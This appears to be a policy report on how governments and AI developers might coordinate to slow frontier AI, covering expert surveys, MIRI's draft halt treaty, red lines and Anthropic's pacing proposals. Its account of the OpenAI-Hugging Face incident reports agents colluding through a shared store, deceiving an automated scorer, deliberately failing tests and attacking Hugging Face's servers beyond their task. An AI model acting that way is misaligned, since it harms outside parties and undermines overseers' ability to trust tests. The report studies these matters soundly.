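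Official policy can also differ from what officials say in a confidential survey. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. Nearly half of the respondents with government experience had served in that department. Their support for restraint shows that a more cautious policy would have sympathisers in the national security community, but not what American negotiators would accept.

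The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. The institute recruited through professional networks and acknowledges that its respondents may be unusually interested in AI risks. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also runs a campaign to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the organisation's national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, called at the launch event for detailed official talks with China on subjects including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, but this was policy advice rather than a survey result.

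The survey closed just before the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident became public. Respondents may have become more worried about loss of control since then, but it is harder to guess whether that would make them more supportive of cooperating with China.

The expert surveys are also not fully independent of one another. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led this survey, and Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote RAND's study of feasibility, are both listed as authors on the Delphi study of AI risks. Many of that study's authors also served on its panel. The studies agree partly because their contributors belong to the same professional circle.

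### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

Experts expect much less coordination between governments than they hope for. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 to a survey about AI and world order in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports how coherent respondents expected AI governance to be. The scale ran from a competing framework in each major country up to 100, where all major countries follow common rules that can be enforced. The median score was 29, and more than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50.

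A low score is compatible with narrower forms of coordination. Two governments could set up a hotline, or six companies could agree on testing standards, while most countries kept their own rules. The result therefore counts more against a global treaty than against an agreed pace among a few developers.

The CFR also asked what might produce a binding multilateral agreement. The largest group of respondents, though not a majority, chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, and respondents expected the European Union to be another important driver. Choosing this route did not mean they expected anyone to take it. Brandt and Segal call such a deal "a dim prospect" that would leave most of the world on the sidelines in their shorter account of the findings, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

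That account also describes a serious AI accident as the "most likely trigger for change" in the view of more than 70% of respondents, but the full results support a weaker claim. The survey asked how various events would affect governance if they happened, not which was most likely to trigger change. More than 70% thought that a serious accident would make governance more coherent. About as many thought the same of a binding treaty, which is unsurprising because a treaty creates common rules. Still, only 9% expected an accident to make little difference, so most thought that governments could change course after one.

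If they are right, preparation could matter even while agreement looks unlikely. A respondent to the summit survey argued for preparing now, so that a crisis short of catastrophe would lead to the best possible response. Governments that had already worked out inspection methods and draft terms would have more options in the weeks after an accident. But a crisis can also make countries less willing to cooperate. In the CFR survey, 53% expected a conflict between the United States and China to fragment governance further, and an accident that one country blamed on the other might have a similar effect.

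Respondents were pessimistic about international rules, and only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. The survey does not establish whether national or international rules would be easier to improve, but it gives little reason to assume that national regulation will succeed where diplomacy fails.

These forecasts come mostly from one side of the rivalry. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. More respondents considered themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations (73%) than with technical developments in AI (39%). That background helps in judging whether governments will agree, but it helps less in judging whether new verification technology might make agreement easier.

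### The gap between wanting and expecting

About three times as many members of the 2024 European panel thought strong global treaties or governing bodies were desirable as thought they were likely. This is the most direct measure of the gap between what experts want and what they expect. The other surveys don't provide a comparable figure. For example, the CFR's forecast reflects foreign policy experts' views on China-US relations, while the summit's list of priorities reflects AI safety specialists' views on common rules.

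According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Because their companies compete, this is some evidence that two rivals might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, though it does not show what either would give up to get one.

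Low expectations can make agreement harder if each party would hold back only when it trusts the others to do the same. In that case, evidence that rivals privately want restraint could help.

A pessimistic forecast also doesn't settle whether coordination deserves more effort, because that effort might raise the chances of an unlikely agreement enough to be worthwhile. Researchers would learn more that is useful by asking experts how much a given programme of talks, verification research or public campaigning would change the odds.

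A survey of experts would also need respondents from both the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking AI experts in both countries what risks they see and which methods seem most promising against each. According to the paper, such a survey would probably find many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but it could reveal unexpected common ground between experts in the two countries.

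The table sets out what each group was answering, which matters more than the order in which coordination happened to come.

| Survey | Who answered | What the questions covered | Where coordination came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Wanting: which fields need more resources | China-US relations in the top group of 14 fields |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | 107 people knowledgeable about AI governance | Wanting: funding for 53 goals, and an overall plan | Limits on sharing apply to the results |
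| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Danger and responsibility: 24 risks | Competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks; no ranking of remedies |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 AI researchers | Wanting: limits and other safeguards for automated AI research | Split on red lines; almost all for transparency |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners and experts | Mostly wanting: limits on military AI and nuclear safeguards | 72% of those answering the nuclear section for confidence-building measures |
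| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | 362 respondents, mostly in North America | Expecting: AI governance in 2035 | Over 80% expected low coherence; a US-China deal seen as the likeliest route to binding rules |
| European Policy Delphi, 2024 | 29 experts across two rounds | Both: possible futures for AI and its governance | Strong global treaties or bodies desirable to 86%, likely to 28% |

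## The case for a binding international limit on AI development

Most of the foreign policy experts who answered the Council on Foreign Relations' survey doubted that the major countries would share enforceable AI rules by 2035. Supporters of a binding international limit want to make such rules more likely, because they think nothing weaker would remove the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, has drafted a detailed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

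### The argument for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft for MIRI, start from the premise that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with what people intend. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from its weights why it made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still word requests so that models break their developers' rules, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks.

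These failures show that present training methods are unreliable, but not that a superintelligence built with them would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower figure.

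The second premise is that a system beyond human control would harm everyone, including its makers. A government that builds a nuclear weapon can expect to control it, but a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rivals. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat on an agreement, but those who thought they could control such a system would see a decisive advantage in building it first. The case for a treaty therefore depends on governments coming to share MIRI's view of the danger, and MIRI acknowledges that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop.

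No company or country can safely stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among leading American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that none of them can risk going first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a limit must cover every state capable of building superintelligence, including those that would rather not join.

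Supporters also think governments should act soon. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for another alarming incident. Scher and colleagues argue that acting early would require far less intrusive monitoring. Before the dangerous systems exist, inspectors mainly have to watch for large training runs. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control how people run it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not clearly pose this problem. By July 2026, employees of frontier companies were asking for tools to slow automated AI research, so an agreement signed now might already need the more intrusive controls.

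### What the draft agreement would do

Article I would commit each member not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so enforcers would not have to prove a developer's intentions.

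Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, oversee training and update definitions. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

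The caps on training appear in Articles II and IV, which count the total number of operations a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the Technical Body makes an exception |
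| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned, with the same exceptions |

MIRI's proposed ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold for the much milder duties in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times MIRI's proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the frontier to leave a margin for better training methods. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

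Articles V to VII would require owners to keep any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors. The Technical Body would also monitor chip factories and sales. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a group small enough to escape the rule would be of little use for banned training. Inspectors might still be unable to find larger groups that owners had hidden.

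### Restricting research

Limits on compute would not stay effective for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations, which nobody would have to report, could produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 at the start.

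Article VIII would therefore restrict work on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on designing better AI chips. The Technical Body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Article IX would require each country to have an agency that penalises offenders. It would also allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

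A ban might drive this research underground. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the proposal, reply that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. Most researchers also want legal, paid work. The draft cites an international centre, set up in 1994, that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. But Scher and colleagues concede that officials could miss a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. The ban would probably slow mainstream research a great deal but protect much less against a breakthrough from an unexpected direction.

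It could also hinder the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for. Methods that make a model more obedient often also make it more useful, so officials would repeatedly have to decide whether a project was safety work or banned capabilities work. The Technical Body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, but the draft leaves much of this boundary to be settled later.

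### What would stay legal, and what the world would lose

People could keep using the AI models that existed when the agreement began, including through services such as ChatGPT, as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Companies could still develop specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and driving. Private owners would keep their data centres. Because nobody can recall the open-weight models already in circulation, the draft would limit only how much further anyone could train them.

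The main loss from a limit would be whatever benefits more capable general-purpose models might have brought. The drafters accept this loss, along with harm to industry and financial markets and the end of America's technological lead. Whether the limit is worth these losses depends heavily on the size of the risk.

If a 30-year halt removed a 10% chance of extinction, it would save 800 million lives on average, counting only the eight billion people alive today. To outweigh that, AI developed during those 30 years would have to prevent about 27 million deaths a year, more than 40% of the worldwide total. If the original risk was 1%, the figure falls to 2.7 million a year, which better medicine might plausibly achieve. This estimate leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for a halt, and the chance that the halt fails, which would weaken it.

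### Outsiders and enforcement

Countries that stayed out would lose access to most AI hardware, because under Article VI members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. They could still rent monitored computing power in member countries. MIRI expects these restrictions to encourage most states to join, given the combined influence of the United States and China.

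Article XII would also allow enforcement against non-members. If there were credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. Other members would agree not to retaliate. David Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat.

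Allowing strikes on data centres is the most dangerous part of the proposal, since a strike in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. The drafters argue that states would act against dangerous AI development with or without a treaty, and that spelling out the consequences strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. But a member could judge the evidence itself and strike before the Council reviewed its decision. Because the Council acts by consensus, its two founders, the United States and China, could each block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Other countries could not, so the problem may be the Council's unequal power over states rather than the unlimited power that some critics fear.

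Governments could also misuse domestic monitoring of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrowly limiting the authorities' powers and sharing control between countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, the agreement would create new surveillance powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent.

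### How a halt would end

Article XV gives the agreement no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Development would then resume in a single, globally monitored project. The agreement's articles do not include these conditions. They provide for a review conference every three years, but the United States or China could veto any relaxation.

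A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still face strikes afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters know these terms may not be enough, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

A longer pause gives new governments more chances to abandon it. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Some who favour a shorter pause hope that stronger but still controllable AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem, and that stronger ones may be untrustworthy. Neither side can test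 its view without building some of those systems.

A halt could also end in a sudden leap in AI capabilities if developers had accumulated chips and ideas in the meantime. The research ban would limit the stock of ideas, and Article VI would let the Council cap chip production at roughly what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. These measures would help if governments ended the halt by agreement, but if it collapsed, a country with working data centres could still resume training quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would end most of the uses the draft tries to preserve.

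MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and its *Summary* (2026) describes a path that begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could check. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. A government could support these early steps without accepting a halt or committing itself to go further.

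### How much safer an agreement might make the world

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under four plans, from Plan A, in which the world tries hardest, to Plan D, in which it tries least. He put the risk at about 7% under Plan A, a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He put it at about 45% under Plan D, which is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plans B and C fall between the two.

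These numbers are one person's judgement. Greenblatt has a good record on shorter-term questions, and ranked second among 413 entries for accuracy in forecasting AI in 2025, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But that record is only modest evidence that Greenblatt can accurately forecast an unprecedented event under a hypothetical treaty.

Greenblatt now expects a significantly smaller reduction, depending on how well governments carry out the plan. An advocate who had relied on the original figures took the newer ones to mean that a strong agreement would lower the chance of takeover from about 45% to 19%. That would still be a large benefit, but much of the risk would remain.

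The treaty would account for only part of the reduction, because governments and companies in a world that could agree on Plan A would also be taking safety far more seriously in other ways. Plan A is also a slowdown, so its figures are not estimates of what MIRI's longer and stricter halt would achieve.

### Red lines and a conditional ban

Other proposals would impose narrower limits on states. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, political figures and campaign groups launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Possible prohibitions include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval. With weeks left before the deadline, the United States and China have committed only to an incident channel and a dialogue.

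Red lines would preserve far more of AI's benefits than a cap on training, because developers could keep building larger models that stayed within them. They may also be easier to agree on one at a time. For instance, almost all the American national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 supported keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. But a ban on a dangerous ability works only if tests detect the ability before it causes harm. MIRI's cap would avoid relying on those tests by applying before training starts, but it would also stop some harmless models.

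The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is closer to MIRI's position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the statement, and the first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported 50,000 signatures soon afterwards.

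Its signatories could agree partly because the text leaves the difficult choices open. It sets no compute threshold and does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or which country's public must approve. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign it and still oppose MIRI's cap, which would stop the training of models far less capable than a superintelligence.

A 2026 declaration in *Say No To Reckless AI*, on the campaign site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the conditional ban and adds something like red lines, which would forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, control weapons of mass destruction or resist being shut down. The rule on self-improvement could affect developers much sooner than a ban on superintelligence, depending on how much human involvement the rule required.

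### The Team Human campaign

Supporters of a limit have also tried to build the political will that MIRI's draft lacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some AI safety groups were sponsoring social media posts and working with popular online creators to warn the public about superintelligence. By autumn, YouTube creators including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt were fronting a petition called Team Human, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

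Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* states one demand, to slow AI down, but its plan also calls for governments to track advanced chips, for the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together, and for an international watchdog to check that they do. The campaign also supports the superintelligence statement's conditional ban. A signatory could reasonably want only the slowdown, which is compatible with either an agreed pace of development or a halt.

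The creators' channels have more than 300 million subscribers in total, but that figure counts many people more than once, and perhaps few of them have signed. The signatories' reasons vary. One creator cites the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, while others mention the environment and misinformation. This breadth may help persuade lawmakers that voters care about AI, but lawmakers can learn little from it about which limits those voters would accept. The campaign also cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

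Team Human cites nuclear non-proliferation, the repair of the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox as evidence that countries can cooperate. Smallpox is the weakest comparison, because no country wanted to keep the disease. The ozone treaty is closer, since governments banned profitable chemicals, but industry could develop substitutes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted a technology that gave states power, though it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would subject the two leading AI powers to the same cap on training as everyone else.

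## The case for a pace agreed among developers and backed by governments

MIRI's treaty would stop the main business of frontier AI companies. Several of their leaders favour a milder measure, in which all the companies keep developing AI but slow down together, with governments enforcing the terms. The idea advanced quickly in 2026, from a request for preparatory work in July to an outline for a federal law in November.

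### The July statement

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wanted the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

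Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The signatories therefore included both people who wanted preparations and people who wanted a slowdown.

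### Faster self-improvement

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in June that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind" the risk of cyberattacks. By 12 September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared, two developments had convinced him that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest more in safety.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, capabilities may grow faster than researchers can learn to understand and control them. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

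METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the claim at Anthropic between August and October by analysing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

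The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Amodei was probably right that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but the evidence is weaker for less well-defined work and for other companies.

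Faster progress also makes it harder for a company to recognise when it has reached the limits it set for itself. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

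### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The other development was the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

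On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tests were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified weakness, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed one another's activity in a shared software store and used the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

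Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any test. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of agents then cooperated on ways to fool the scorer, and some risked failing their own tests to gain information for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

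According to Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, OpenAI's official explanation is that the agents were looking for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests to establish that a model is safe. However, the agents whose reasoning the investigators read were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people.

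The investigation team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The team's remit excluded OpenAI's own response to the incident. Leech and Fraser add that on three occasions OpenAI had detected security problems or misbehaviour and either dismissed or failed to escalate them. Slower development would help with this only if companies used the extra time to follow up warnings.

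Leech and Fraser also think the incident fits the hypothesis that such extreme misbehaviour currently occurs only in particular conditions, such as impossible tasks. If so, better tests might prevent many repeats without any slowdown. Amodei's argument is about what would happen if the next such failure involved much more capable agents.

### Three steps towards a common pace

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. The September essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

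Each frontier developer would first admit embedded evaluators. Rivals would have little reason to believe a company's promise to slow down unless someone inside the company could check that it was being kept. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would support them where competition law prevents such agreements.

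The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit recursive self-improvement harder still.

Amodei compares this last limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. If both countries slow from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one, neither loses much of its relative position. The comparison is weaker when it comes to verifying compliance, because research progress is harder to measure than the number of missiles.

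### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei proposed putting much of this into American law. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) sets out the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. The table compares the principles with Anthropic's voluntary actions.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
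|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block a release or internal training | Works with outside evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture |
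| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Has given a METR team such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of frontier models |

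The proposals apply to models that a company uses only internally, which most rules on model releases would not cover. This matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up AI research long before customers can use it.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could mostly exceed. He adds that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

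### How the speed limit would work

AI models already do routine jobs for their developers, such as writing code that filters training data. What Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement is the other extreme, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these extremes. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

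Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 120 days and would normally use each one for research immediately. A 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers without the newest model about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so 75% of the time. If faster research shortened the gap between models to 60 days, a 90-day wait would keep those researchers at least one generation behind. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up.

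Research would continue with older models in the meantime, so the overall delay would be smaller than these percentages suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delay with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

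In the estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. The agency would also have to distinguish research that improves capabilities from safety research, which Anthropic's own waiting period permits.

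### What Anthropic has done alone

In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and workspace. The 14-day wait followed in November.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

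The 14-day wait may delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to Lifland's forecasting model, because Anthropic's other research can continue while pretraining waits. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. By the same method, the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

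Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve.

### How other companies responded

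Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the September essay the day it appeared. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*. He promised that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators. He also welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law. According to ABC News, OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

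Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with both, also said that AI development needed to slow down. According to Parekh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had written in July that society "might not be ready" for the current rate of progress, but he was commenting personally on the employees' statement, not replying to Amodei's plan on Meta's behalf.

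The competitors agreed to an unusual degree that development should slow down, but they mostly did not say by how much. Altman's promise about evaluators was specific. Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to little until someone proposes a rate, and companies that accept the principle could still disagree about whether models should wait 14 days or 90. President Trump pushed back at first, though the White House accord followed within weeks.

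### What the extra time would be for

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study real failures. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

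The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a thorough inquiry into the incident would need. Investigators would rerun the same models to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. They might also remove parts of the training data to learn which had caused the behaviour. They could not have done any of this with a model from 2023 that was incapable of such an attack.

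The argument is stronger for technical research than for governance. A slowdown in 2023 could have given governments time to develop inspection methods and draft laws. Three years later, the employees who signed the July statement said the world still lacked such tools. Amodei also supports pacing partly because it would allow time for public debate, which did not have to wait for better models.

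The value of studying today's models also doesn't establish when to slow down, because researchers may learn even more from next year's. Amodei's answer has to rest on the danger of waiting, which here is the fear that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who finds that forecast far too alarming could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to slow down later.

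Alaga and Schuett had already suggested, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers respond together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei's fifth principle is similar because it would block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. The waiting period would apply to every new model, whether or not it failed a test, and would give safety researchers some time with it before their colleagues could use it to build another.

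### Should an interested party set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market flotation, which went ahead in November.

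Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. If they earn far less than the employees they work beside, many may eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

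Unlike a paid auditor, METR took no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI for these assessments, although both gave it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But METR still depends on companies for access. In the report on the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

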